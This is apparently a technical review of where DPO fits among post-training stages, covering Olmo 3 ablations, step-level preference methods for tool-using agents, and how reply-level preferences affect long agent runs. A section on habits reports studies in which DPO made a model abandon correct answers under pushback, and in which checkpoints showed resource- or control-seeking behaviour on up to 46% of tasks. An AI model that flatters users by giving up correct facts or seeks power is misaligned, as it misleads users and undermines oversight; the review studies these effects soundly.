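The developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025) contains an unusually direct test of adding DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. For the Think version, the team built 200,000 preference pairs without asking anyone to compare answers. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The team calls this delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality between the two answers. The chosen answer need not be better than what the model being trained can already write.

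SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered a development model's average score on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gain therefore depended on comparing the two answers in each pair.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without each later stage.

| Stages | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 |
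| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 |

DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points without RLVR and by 2.2 points when RLVR followed it, so most of its benefit remained. The model that skipped DPO scored higher on two of the ten tests, by at most half a point. The spread in the team's repeat evaluations implies that chance in scoring would change such an average by only about 0.2 points. But each figure comes from one training run, and training again with a different random seed might change it by more. The team did not try RLVR before DPO.

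The average gains aren't broken down this way for the Instruct version, but its published checkpoints show large changes after both DPO and reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, DPO raised the score only from 81.7 to 82.0, and reinforcement learning raised it to 85.6.

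About half of the Instruct pairs came from the same two Qwen models. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. An early version of this judged set brought no gains. The team suspected that the answers were all too good to differ usefully, so it made sure that weaker models always contributed. Including weaker models suits a developer who wants better mathematics, but not one who wants pairs that differ only in brevity.

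### Habits that came with the pairs

Two models that differ in ability also differ in many habits, and DPO can pass these on to the model it trains. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct on 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer, for example with "That's wrong!" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

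The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs involved conversations of more than one turn, and a user corrected the model on a fact in only 11 pairs. The behaviour appears to come from the difference between the two Qwen models, because the larger one gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller. The rate was 35% when Blank and colleagues trained only on pairs from these two models, and it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

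SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Six other preference losses, including ORPO, IPO and SimPO, produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Merging SFT and preference training into one stage, as ORPO does, therefore doesn't protect against an unwanted difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

DPO does not always make a model more sycophantic. The official Tülu 3 8B model became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, which used pairs of answers from a mixed pool of models. When the training was repeated with answers from the two Qwen models instead, the sycophancy rate more than doubled from its SFT level. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also found that training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on answers from a single pair of models gave consistently low performance. Using answers from a wider range of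 models makes it harder for training to rely on one model's quirks.

### What later reinforcement learning keeps

The sycophancy that Olmo 3 7B picked up in DPO remained stable through RLVR. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that quirks Tülu 3 models learned in SFT sometimes grew and sometimes shrank during DPO and RLVR, but generally did not disappear. The researchers could not predict whether a quirk would grow or shrink.

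Later training can also reverse a shift. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on 76 tasks for behaviour such as seeking resources or control that would help with almost any goal. Such behaviour appeared in 25% of tasks after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% early in RLVR, but 12% in the final model. The rise during DPO is uncertain. Eighteen tasks gained the behaviour and eight lost it, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 13. The later fall, from 29 tasks after DPO to nine in the final model, is much harder to attribute to chance.

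For general chat, the closest thing to a measure of style in the Olmo 3 results is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Think 32B | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% |
| Instruct 7B | 21.8% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2% | 69.7% | 59.8% |

DPO raised the win rate in every version, and reinforcement learning then lowered it in all but one. When the team extended reinforcement learning for Think 32B from 750 to 2,300 steps, the win rate fell to 69.1%, the same as after SFT. Over the same period, the model's score on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The judge may have marked the model down for something new, so a lower win rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model returned to its old style.

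In theory, the KL penalty preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers. Olmo 3 removed this penalty from its reinforcement learning, so the objective no longer favours the mix of styles that DPO produced. The styles that survive then depend more on what the rewards cover. When training started from the 7-billion-parameter Think SFT model, using only instruction-following tasks raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. Using a mixture that included chat prompts, with a language model as judge, improved instruction following about as much and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

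A shop that teaches its model a house style and then trains it to handle orders correctly could lose some of that style if the later training rewards only the order handling. To reduce this loss, the shop could include ordinary customer questions in the later stage and reward the style there too. The size of the loss is uncertain because none of these experiments measured length, tone or layout before and after RLVR while holding everything else constant.

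### Recipes that repeat or drop the preference stage

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers moved from InstructGPT's three-stage sequence, the standard in 2022 and 2023, to recipes with more stages. These later recipes often repeat preference optimisation over several rounds, with new answers each time.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without SFT or preference training. This shows that SFT is not strictly necessary for a large model when a program can check its answers. But DeepSeek used R1-Zero mainly to help train R1, which went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then another round of SFT on selected answers, and then more reinforcement learning.

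In 2026, developers of models such as MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra began to train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model through on-policy distillation. In this method, the model being trained writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. Lambert's outline of the recipe includes SFT and reinforcement learning but no separate DPO stage. Preferences may still affect training, because laboratories rely heavily on language models to grade tasks that a program can't check.

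*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives some experimental evidence for putting distillation before RLVR. Models that started RLVR after on-policy distillation were still improving at step 260, while those that started after SFT stalled by step 100. Some of the SFT models began with more varied token choices and still finished lower, so greater initial variety does not explain the difference. The experiment did not include DPO, so it can't show whether distillation prepares models for RLVR better than preference training does.

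### Which claims have controlled support

| Claim | Controlled evidence | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| A pretrained model needs some SFT before DPO | Yes, strongest for mathematics | 1 to 8 billion |
| With more than about 1,000 examples, adding comparisons beats SFT alone | Yes, with gains that vary by task | 1 to 8 billion |
| The last stage partly undoes the one before | Yes, though the size of the effect is uncertain | 1 and 8 billion |
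| One merged stage can match SFT followed by DPO | Yes for small models, weak at 7 billion | 125 million to 7 billion |
| DPO before RLVR beats RLVR straight after SFT | Yes, in one run | 7 billion |
| SFT then DPO gives better answers than DPO then SFT | No | None |
| DPO then RLVR is better than RLVR then DPO | No | None |

Most of these experiments began with a pretrained model or an SFT checkpoint. The shop would more likely begin with a finished chat model, which already answers questions in usable formats, so it probably doesn't need SFT just to make DPO work. The greater risk is that adding a final round of DPO will weaken something the original developer trained into the model, such as the ability to give accurate warnings or produce valid JSON. The shop should test those skills before and after training, even if all its preference pairs are about tone.

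## Experiments on agents trained with preferences over steps and whole runs

A developer can train the shipping agent on comparisons between two whole runs of the task or between two actions the agent could take at a single moment in a run. DPO works with either kind of pair, but the two kinds differ in how much behaviour each label covers and in how the developer finds out which side was better.

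### Why whole runs make blunt comparisons

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the observations that come back. The observations come from the order system and the customer, so their probabilities are the same for the trained model and the reference model, and they cancel. If the chosen run has actions $a_t$ in states $s_t$, and the rejected run has actions $a'_t$ in states $s'_t$, the DPO margin becomes

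$$m = \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a'_t\mid s'_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'_t\mid s'_t)}$$

A state here means everything the agent has seen and done so far. Each training step applies a single weight, $\sigma(-m)$, to the whole expression. Every action in the chosen run therefore gets the same upward weight, and every action in the rejected run gets the same downward weight, whatever each contributed. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, give this as the main reason whole-run DPO learns inefficiently from long tasks.

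Suppose two runs begin with the same order look-up. In the first, the agent enters the new address correctly and sends a one-sentence reply. In the second, it enters the wrong house number and sends a warm paragraph. The first run wins. The identical look-ups cancel out, but training discourages the warm paragraph with the same weight as the wrong house number. Over thousands of pairs, such incidental differences average out if warmth is unrelated to success. But a run of 20 steps contains many more of them than a run of four, so the developer needs more pairs.

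Truong and colleagues' remedy is to match similar steps in the two runs and compare them one by one. This makes the comparisons finer, but the labels still come from the final result, so a sensible action in a failed run counts as rejected.

The method for choosing pairs also favors short runs. A run scores 1 for a correct result, minus up to 0.05 for its tool calls and up to 0.05 for its steps, both relative to the largest number in the group. The highest-scoring run is chosen and the lowest-scoring run is rejected. A correct run always scores higher than a wrong one. But if all the runs are correct, their scores differ only by how many tool calls and steps they use, so a run in which the agent asks the customer to confirm the new address scores lower than one in which it doesn't ask.

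### The expert's action against the model's own mistake

*Agentic-DPO* compares actions from the same state. At each step of a recorded expert run, the model in training proposes four actions. The method discards any that a program can't parse and any that are equivalent to the expert's action, such as the same tool call with its arguments in a different order. The remaining action with the highest probability under the model becomes the rejected action, and the expert's action becomes the chosen one. If none remain, the method skips that step.

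For example, after finding the order, the expert might check whether the parcel has left, while the model's most likely alternative is to change the address immediately. The resulting pair teaches the model to check first, but doesn't directly teach it how to word the closing message. The model never carries out the actions it proposes, so training doesn't need a working order system.

Training starts with SFT on the expert runs, which produces the reference model. The preference stage then adds half of the SFT loss to the DPO loss at every step. The model proposes new actions in each of five rounds so that the rejected actions reflect its current mistakes. The method uses a very low β of 0.008 and divides it by the square root of the longer action's length so that long actions don't dominate.

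An agent's action is also a piece of text in a particular format. In one of the paper's examples, the expert looks up a customer with a tool called `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. This call appears in training in two syntaxes and under two tool names, which makes four versions. The chosen and rejected actions in a pair always share a version. Another variation inserts a failed tool call earlier in the history without changing the correct next action. DPO only requires the chosen text to become more likely relative to the rejected text, which a model could achieve by learning the spelling of a tool's name. Varying the format leaves only the decision constant across versions.

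The main test was τ-bench retail, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a simulated shop's tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, averaged over three training runs. GRPO is a form of online reinforcement learning that compares several fresh runs of each task.

| Training | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
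| SFT | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| SFT with re-rendering | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| DPO on whole runs | 28.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| GRPO | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

For the largest model, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled the success rate of SFT and roughly tied with GRPO, with a gap of 1.4 points that is smaller than the variation between training runs. Its practical advantage over GRPO is shorter training steps. An Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because GRPO has to generate new conversations each time.

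Whole-run DPO beat SFT by 10 to 12 points on the two smaller models. On the largest model, its results had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so at least one of the three training runs probably went badly wrong.

The gain from preference training depended on the task. For the 9-billion-parameter model on τ-bench, re-rendering the SFT data raised success by 2 points, and preference training added almost 18 more. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, re-rendering raised accuracy from 78.5% to 92.2%, and preference training then raised it to 94.1%. On Mind2Web, where the agent operates web pages, re-rendering added 7 points and preference training added 12.

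### What happens when parts of the method are missing

The paper reports tests of models with one component removed at a time on StableToolBench, both in the usual format and with changes such as renamed tools or reordered arguments. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Usual format | Changed formats |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% | 52.3% |
| SFT with re-rendering | 83.4% | 81.1% |
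| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| Agentic-DPO without re-rendering | 88.0% | 76.6% |
| Agentic-DPO without the added SFT loss | 72.5% | 68.2% |
| Agentic-DPO without SFT first | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without SFT first, the model scored zero because a program couldn't parse any of its actions, so none could be carried out. Raghavendra and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in mathematics, where DPO alone didn't teach pretrained models the required answer format.

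The row without the added SFT loss is more surprising because preference training alone made the model about 11 points worse. This stage started from the model trained with SFT and re-rendering, which scored 83.4%. Gemma3-4B, from a different model family, lost about 10 points in the same way. Likelihood displacement would explain this, since an expert's tool call and the model's nearly correct one often share most of their text.

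Removing the re-rendering barely affected accuracy in the usual format, but it widened the gap between the usual and changed formats from 5.4 to 11.4 points. For Gemma, the gap grew from 3.7 to 10.4 points. This supports the idea that DPO can learn the format along with the decision, but it doesn't show that DPO is more prone to this than SFT, because plain SFT left a gap of 4.8 points in Qwen and 15.3 in Gemma. The paper also reports two incompatible figures for SFT with re-rendering under changed formats, 81% and about 61%, so it is unclear how much the preference stage adds there.

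Two features of the method limit what it can teach. First, it makes pairs only at states that the expert visited. The expert's runs may never include a state where the agent has already sent the wrong address, and the inserted failures imitate only simple versions of that state. Second, and more important for choices among acceptable actions, the filter removes proposals that are the same as the expert's action but keeps different ones that are equally good. If the expert changes the address and reports back, and the model proposes asking the customer to confirm first, the model's reasonable proposal becomes the rejected action.

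### Keeping several successful actions

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for states with more than one good action. The method takes a successful run and restores the environment to its state at up to five points along the way. At each point, a much larger expert model proposes up to three actions that differ from the original. The expert then plays out the rest of the task after each action, and the environment returns success or failure, which gives a set of actions from the same state with known outcomes.

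Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) treats pairs from this set in two ways. When one action succeeded and the other failed, it uses the ordinary DPO loss. When both succeeded, it trains towards fixed target odds:

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the shipping agent has found the parcel in the warehouse. After SFT, it asks the customer to confirm the new address 20% of the time and changes it immediately 50% of the time, and both actions lead to a correct result. With α = 1, the target keeps the odds of asking versus changing immediately at 2 to 5, as training on ties does in theory. With α = 0, the two actions become equally likely. Ko and colleagues mostly used α = 0.5, which gives odds of about 5 to 8. At their β of 0.1, this is the same as running DPO on a vote of roughly 51 to 49 in favour of asking.

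The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, trained on BabyAI (finding and moving objects in a grid of rooms), BabaIsAI (puzzles in which the player can change the rules) and WebShop (buying a product that fits a description). All the preference methods learned from the same sets of actions. Coverage is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of runs, so eight strategies in 20 runs give 0.40.

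| Training | Average success | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Tie-aware DPO (Rao-Kupper) | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Tie-aware DPO (Davidson) | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DPO made the agent slightly more successful and noticeably less varied. Two versions of DivPO, which pairs rare good answers with common bad ones, did about the same as DPO.

Coverage counts failed runs in the denominator, so a model can score higher by succeeding more often, without being more varied. Dividing coverage by success gives a rough number of strategies per successful run, which is 0.55 after SFT, 0.46 after DPO and 0.53 after DDO. DPO narrowed the agent's behaviour, but DDO seems to have kept about as much variety as the SFT model while succeeding more often.

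The size of these effects is uncertain. On WebShop, DDO succeeded in 18 of 50 shopping sessions (0.36) and DPO in 13 (0.26), and the coverage figures come from only three sessions with 20 runs each. The definition of a strategy also varies. On WebShop, searching for a "blue coated steel end table" with or without the hyphen is the same strategy, but refining the search after looking at a product is different from refining it after turning the page. On BabyAI, the researchers removed turns that cancelled out, but an unnecessary detour could still count as a new strategy.

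### Why ties didn't help here

In the translation experiments, losses that allowed for ties matched DPO's quality and kept the model closer to its reference. Here they lowered average success. Most of the drop came from BabaIsAI, where success fell from 0.94 with DPO to 0.80 and 0.77 with the two tie-aware losses. On BabyAI, both did slightly better than DPO. It isn't clear why they did worse on BabaIsAI. Two actions that both led to success under the expert may not be equally good for a small model that must finish the task alone, but Ko and colleagues didn't test this.

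On BabyAI, coverage fell from 0.49 to 0.42 with α = 1, even though the target at that setting is to leave the odds between successful actions exactly as they were after SFT. Lanchantin and colleagues found something similar when a reward for valid formatting narrowed their model's choice of names. In both cases, training favoured some good options over others although the objective didn't reward doing so. With α = 0.5, coverage was 0.52, so mildly favouring the rarer action may be necessary just to offset this drift.

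Sampling at a higher temperature is an easier way to get variety. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased the DPO model's coverage from 0.31 to 0.39 and reduced its success only from 0.68 to 0.67, although Ko and colleagues describe this as trading success for coverage. DDO's higher success rate is therefore a better argument for using it than the variety it provides.

DDO also did much better than imitation. The SFT model that training started from averaged 0.86 success on BabyAI and BabaIsAI. Further SFT on the successful actions alone lowered the average to 0.64, while the same number of training steps with DDO, which compares successful actions with failed ones, raised it to 0.96.

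Variety could help an agent recover from trouble, since an agent that knows only one route is stuck when that route is closed. To test this, Ko and colleagues took successful BabyAI runs, replaced one action in the middle with a different valid one, and let the same model continue. Models trained with DDO recovered in 75.2% of cases, and those trained with DPO in 69.7%. With at most 120 runs per method, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

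### Finding the step that mattered

Ko and colleagues also tried a method that takes less effort than restoring a state and playing out the alternatives. They sampled separate runs of the same task, found the first point where a successful run and a failed run differed, and compared the two actions there. DPO on these pairs lowered the success rate from the SFT model's 0.82 to 0.76 on BabyAI, and from 0.90 to 0.78 on BabaIsAI. Almost 80% of the pairs came from the first fifth of the run, because separate runs tend to diverge early. The first difference is often harmless, and the mistake that causes the failure comes later.

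Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, used pairs of this kind but checked them first. The agent was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model working on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with simulated customers in airline, retail, telecom and banking services. Tang used the benchmark's annotations of correct actions to drop a pair if the successful run contained an error before the two runs diverged, or if the rejected action was correct. These doubtful pairs made up between 12% and 26% of the candidates in three of the domains, and 57% in retail.

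Training with DPO on the 161 remaining pairs produced a small gain. The original model's average reward was 0.304. Adding ToolGraph, a guide to the order in which to use the tools, raised it to 0.338, and adding DPO raised it to 0.355. The gain from DPO is likely to be smaller on new tasks, because the pairs came from the same tasks as the test and Tang chose the best of 16 training settings by their results on those tasks.

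In the worst setting Tang describes, the margin between chosen and rejected actions reached 5.05, compared with 2.83 in the best setting, so a developer who looked only at the margin would have picked the worse model. In the worst setting, the chosen actions had become less likely than in the reference model, and performance in the airline and retail domains collapsed. In the best setting, the chosen actions had become slightly more likely.

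An earlier attempt failed for a different reason. Tang trained the model without the tool guide in its prompt and then used it with the guide, and the average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. No choice of pairs helped much in telecom, where about half the runs used all 50 steps looking things up and never reached an action worth comparing.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, restored states as Ko and colleagues did, but had the model being trained finish each run. They built simulated services with programs that check the final result. At up to ten points in a run, they kept the model's original decision, sampled two others, and had the model complete the task from each. They included a pair of decisions in the dataset only if one led to success and the other to failure, which gave 1,150 pairs.

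Chosen and rejected turns averaged 68 and 70 tokens, so the labels had almost no overall bias towards long or short actions. That is rare among the preference datasets in this field, and it follows from basing the labels on the results of the runs. But this way of labelling can also reject a sound action because the model blundered ten steps later. When a strong expert finishes the runs, as in Ko and colleagues' method, the labels reflect what was possible after each action, whether or not the small model could have done it.

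The table shows the scores of Yuan and colleagues' model, which has 30 billion parameters, on three tests of tool use.

| Training | τ²-bench | BFCL v4 | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| SFT on about 30,000 runs | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |
| DPO on 1,150 pairs | 88.2 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

SFT produced most of the improvement. DPO's gain on MCP-Atlas was three tasks out of 89, and its gain on τ²-bench came entirely from the retail tasks. These results are respectable for so few preference pairs, but it would take a second training run to show how reliable they are.

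If no program can check the result, another model can judge it. Ashraf, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *MATRIX*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that works with images and documents. At each step the agent proposed several actions and carried them all out, and a language model picked the best based on the results. On the Agent-X test, the agent's accuracy in reaching the goal was 0.31 after SFT, 0.37 with ORPO and 0.39 with DPO on about 11,000 pairs. The judge compares only the immediate results of actions, so it can miss a mistake whose consequences appear later. The method does not link these judgments to the whole run, which Ashraf and colleagues list among its limitations.

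The methods differ most in what they do with a second good action.

| Method | What makes an action the chosen one | What happens to another good action |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic-DPO* | The expert took it | Rejected, if it is the model's likeliest alternative |
| Ashraf and colleagues | A language model picked it | Rejected |
| Tang | It came from a successful run | Pair dropped, if the annotations mark it as correct |
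| Yuan and colleagues | The model went on to succeed | No pair made |
| Ko and colleagues | The expert went on to succeed | Kept, with target odds |

For the shipping agent, the first two methods could train away the habit of asking for confirmation just because an expert or a judge usually skipped it. Tang's filter and the method of Yuan and colleagues avoid labelling the habit as a mistake, but their losses don't prevent it from drifting. Only DDO sets a target for how often the agent should ask for confirmation and how often it should skip it.

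### What these methods need

Playing out alternatives requires an environment that the developer can rewind. A shop can rewind a test copy of its order system and a simulated customer, but not a real shipment or a conversation with a real customer. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover real agents whose actions can't be undone, and suggest simulators or logs of similar situations as substitutes. Agentic-DPO and Tang's method can work from recorded runs, but they learn nothing about actions or states that don't appear in those runs.

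The models are also small, with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, scored 92.0 on τ²-bench without any of this training. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so it would produce fewer pairs in which one action succeeds and the other fails. More of its choices would be between actions that all work, and most of these methods ignore or mislabel such choices. Ko and colleagues repeated their BabyAI experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, and DDO raised success from 0.85 to 0.91 and coverage from 0.42 to 0.45, much as it had with the smaller model. But even the larger model is much smaller than those that shops are likely to use.

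### When every run succeeds but users differ

The experiments above all ranked actions by success. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, studied a phone-operating agent whose runs all complete the task but suit different users. For each of 151 tasks, such as opening a link in a browser or ordering food, annotators recorded one run for a user who prioritizes privacy and one for a user who prioritizes convenience. The privacy-first run might turn on private browsing, refuse a permission or log out at the end. Each pair of runs is used twice, once for each type of user, and the run that suits the user described in the prompt is labelled as preferred.

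This is the closest that agent research comes to the choice between a sentence, a list and a warm paragraph, because both runs are acceptable and which is better depends on the user. It also shows the weakness of comparing whole runs, since the two runs share most of their steps and differ in length. Lin and colleagues line the runs up and fill the gaps in the shorter one with a placeholder meaning "no action". Their method, TIPO, gives each pair of steps a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the two steps differ in privacy, so refusing a permission counts for a lot and opening the browser for almost nothing. TIPO ignores a pair if the chosen side is only a placeholder.

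The trained agent was a 3-billion-parameter model. Step success is how often the agent's steps matched those in the annotators' runs, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would finish the task on a real phone. The other two scores measure how much the agent did of what suited the user, and how much it did of what suited the opposite kind of user.

| Training | Step success | Suited to the user | Suited to the opposite user |
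|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 40.7 | 83.7 |
| SFT | 65.2% | 36.9 | 34.7 |
| DPO | 65.3% | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| TIPO | 65.6% | 46.2 | 22.7 |

Ordinary DPO lowered both scores by similar amounts. The agent did less of everything that distinguished the two users but got no better at telling them apart. TIPO raised the first score and lowered the second, and step success stayed about the same. The first score was 38.9 with the weights but without the special treatment of placeholders, so both parts of the method seem to matter.

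The researchers also counted the tasks on which the agent behaved in recognisably different ways for the two users. The share was 59.3% with SFT or DPO and 66.7% with TIPO. These percentages fit a test set of 27 tasks, which would make the improvement two tasks. The untrained model, which had only the description of the user in its prompt, scored 48.1%, which would be 13 tasks. A stronger model might follow such a description well enough to need no preference training. As with the style of a reply, the shop should therefore try an instruction first, such as "This customer wants to confirm every change before you make it."

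## Effects of reply-level preferences on tasks of many steps

The methods in the last section train a model on its own actions as an agent. Most preference data compares single replies instead, but a developer may still use the resulting model as an agent. Suppose the shop trains its model on pairs like A and C, then has it handle a day's returned parcels, which takes 40 or 50 steps. Even a habit that hardly matters in a single reply could matter a lot when the agent repeats it at every step.

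Reply-level preferences are likely to cause problems in three ways. The agent may write something that a program can't read. It may write long messages that fill the context, the text the model rereads before each step. Or it may write replies that please the customer now but delay the task.

### Output that a program can't read

A model trained to be warm might put "Happy to help!" in front of a tool call, and an order system that accepts only JSON would reject the call. Suppose that 1% of steps fail in this way, independently of one another. A 50-step run then has a $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, chance of containing no failure, so if the agent can't recover from a failure, about 40% of runs fail. If the agent notices nine failures out of ten and repeats the step correctly, the effective failure rate drops to 0.1% per step and about 95% of runs succeed.

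*CapTrack*, a test suite from the information company Thomson Reuters, measures abilities that models lose in later training. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical data, using SFT or DPO. One test measures how many answers a program can parse when models are told to use a set format. After SFT on the legal data, the Llama models' score on this test fell by 9.2%.

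DPO did less damage overall, but the Qwen models' tool-use score fell by 5.3% after DPO, mainly because of failures in tool calls over several turns, where small errors would be expected to accumulate. The score also covers choosing the right tool and filling in its arguments, so the drop doesn't measure format errors alone.

Thomson Reuters then used these tests on a much larger model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how the company adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, for legal, tax and news work. Instead of running a separate SFT stage, the company added an SFT term to the DPO loss. The term's weight was large for data with strict facts or formats, and small or zero where the preference was about style or refusals. The table shows the relative changes after the first, general DPO stage.

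| Ability | Change |
|---|---|
| Multilingual tasks | +9.08% |
| Reasoning | +5.09% |
| Safety and values | +4.52% |
| Default behaviour, such as refusals and verbosity | +0.99% |
| Protocol compliance and execution | −0.26% |
| Coding | −2.92% |
| Writing | −3.29% |

Protocol compliance includes valid formats, tool calls and consistency over several turns. *CapTrack* treats any loss below 1% as no loss, which is sensible for a chatbot but less so for an agent. If the average loss of 0.26% meant that the share of valid steps fell from 99% to 98.74%, the share of 50-step runs without a failure would fall from 61% to 53%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the average covers too many abilities to rule it out.

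These changes are also weak evidence about style, because the training pairs covered mathematics, science, safety and law, and often differed in accuracy. After a second DPO stage and reinforcement learning, the finished model scored higher than the original Qwen on general agent tests (89.1 against 85.5) but lower on coding (39.9 against 43.9). Most of the coding gap already existed in Snowdon, a version of Qwen retrained to follow different values, which scored 40.9.

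### Long messages in the context

Suppose an agent's run has 40 steps, and its message at each step is 200 tokens longer than necessary. The model processes the first message again at 39 later steps, the second at 38, and so on. These 780 repeats add 156,000 tokens of processing, although the context grows by only 8,000 tokens. In this example, the agent is unlikely to run out of context, and the main effect is a slower and more expensive run. Storing the results of earlier processing can reduce both the delay and the expense.

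The extra text might also make the agent's later decisions worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) examines why models fail at tasks revealed to them piece by piece. It identifies wordy answers as a possible cause, since they probably introduce assumptions that draw attention away from what the user said.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether length itself was the problem by editing recorded conversations of this kind. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069. When they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, the gain was 0.068.

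The difference therefore came from the content of the earlier replies rather than from length alone. But a repeated word is easier to ignore than a friendly paragraph that guesses at the customer's wishes. These conversations were also much shorter than 40 steps.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task in one message. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. For the shop, this suggests that one wrong guess about an order harms the result more than many cheerful greetings do.

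Developers can also train agents to write shorter messages to each other. *Optima* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained pairs of agents based on Llama 3 8B. In some tasks, each agent had half of the documents needed to answer a question. In others, one agent solved a problem and the other criticised the solution. The reward for each conversation combined credit for a correct result, a penalty for the number of tokens, and a bonus for natural text, measured by how probable the text was under the original model.

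For DPO, the researchers sampled different next messages from the same point in a conversation and continued each conversation to its end. They chose the message whose continuations earned more reward on average, so it had to be useful as well as short. The table shows results for questions with divided documents (2WikiMultiHopQA) and for school mathematics (GSM8K). The question score measures how well the words of the answer match those of the correct answer.

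| Agents | Question score | Tokens | Mathematics accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, debating in ordinary language | 25.9 | 544 | 72.5% | 515 |
| Untrained, told to use concise formats | 24.7 | 118 | 71.0% | 411 |
| SFT | 72.4 | 61 | 79.5% | 312 |
| DPO | 66.1 | 36 | 78.5% | 270 |
| SFT and DPO in alternation | 74.2 | 55 | 80.4% | 247 |

The large gains in score can't be due to brevity, since the untrained agents that used concise formats did no better than the wordy ones. Training on the task itself is a more likely cause. In a separate test, the token penalty reduced token use in every comparison but had no consistent effect on accuracy. Without the penalty, conversations became 2.7 to 6.3 times as long. Removing it changed the score by one point or less in four of six comparisons, raised it by 6.8 points in another, and lowered it by 10.7 points in the last.

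Messages can also become too short. When Chen, Yuan and colleagues removed the bonus for natural text, most conversations shrank further and scores fell in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.5 points. The agents often left out information that their partners needed. A shipping reply that omits the warehouse condition carries the same risk, but here another model has to fill the gap and may do so with made-up information.

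These short exchanges between small models without tools show that much of what agents write to each other is unnecessary, but they don't show how a preference for long replies to people would affect a 40-step task.

### Replies that please now and delay the task

A customer with two open orders writes, "Please change the address on my order." The agent could promise to change it right away or ask which order the customer means. A rater who sees only the agent's next reply may well prefer the promise, even though the agent has to ask to know which order to change.

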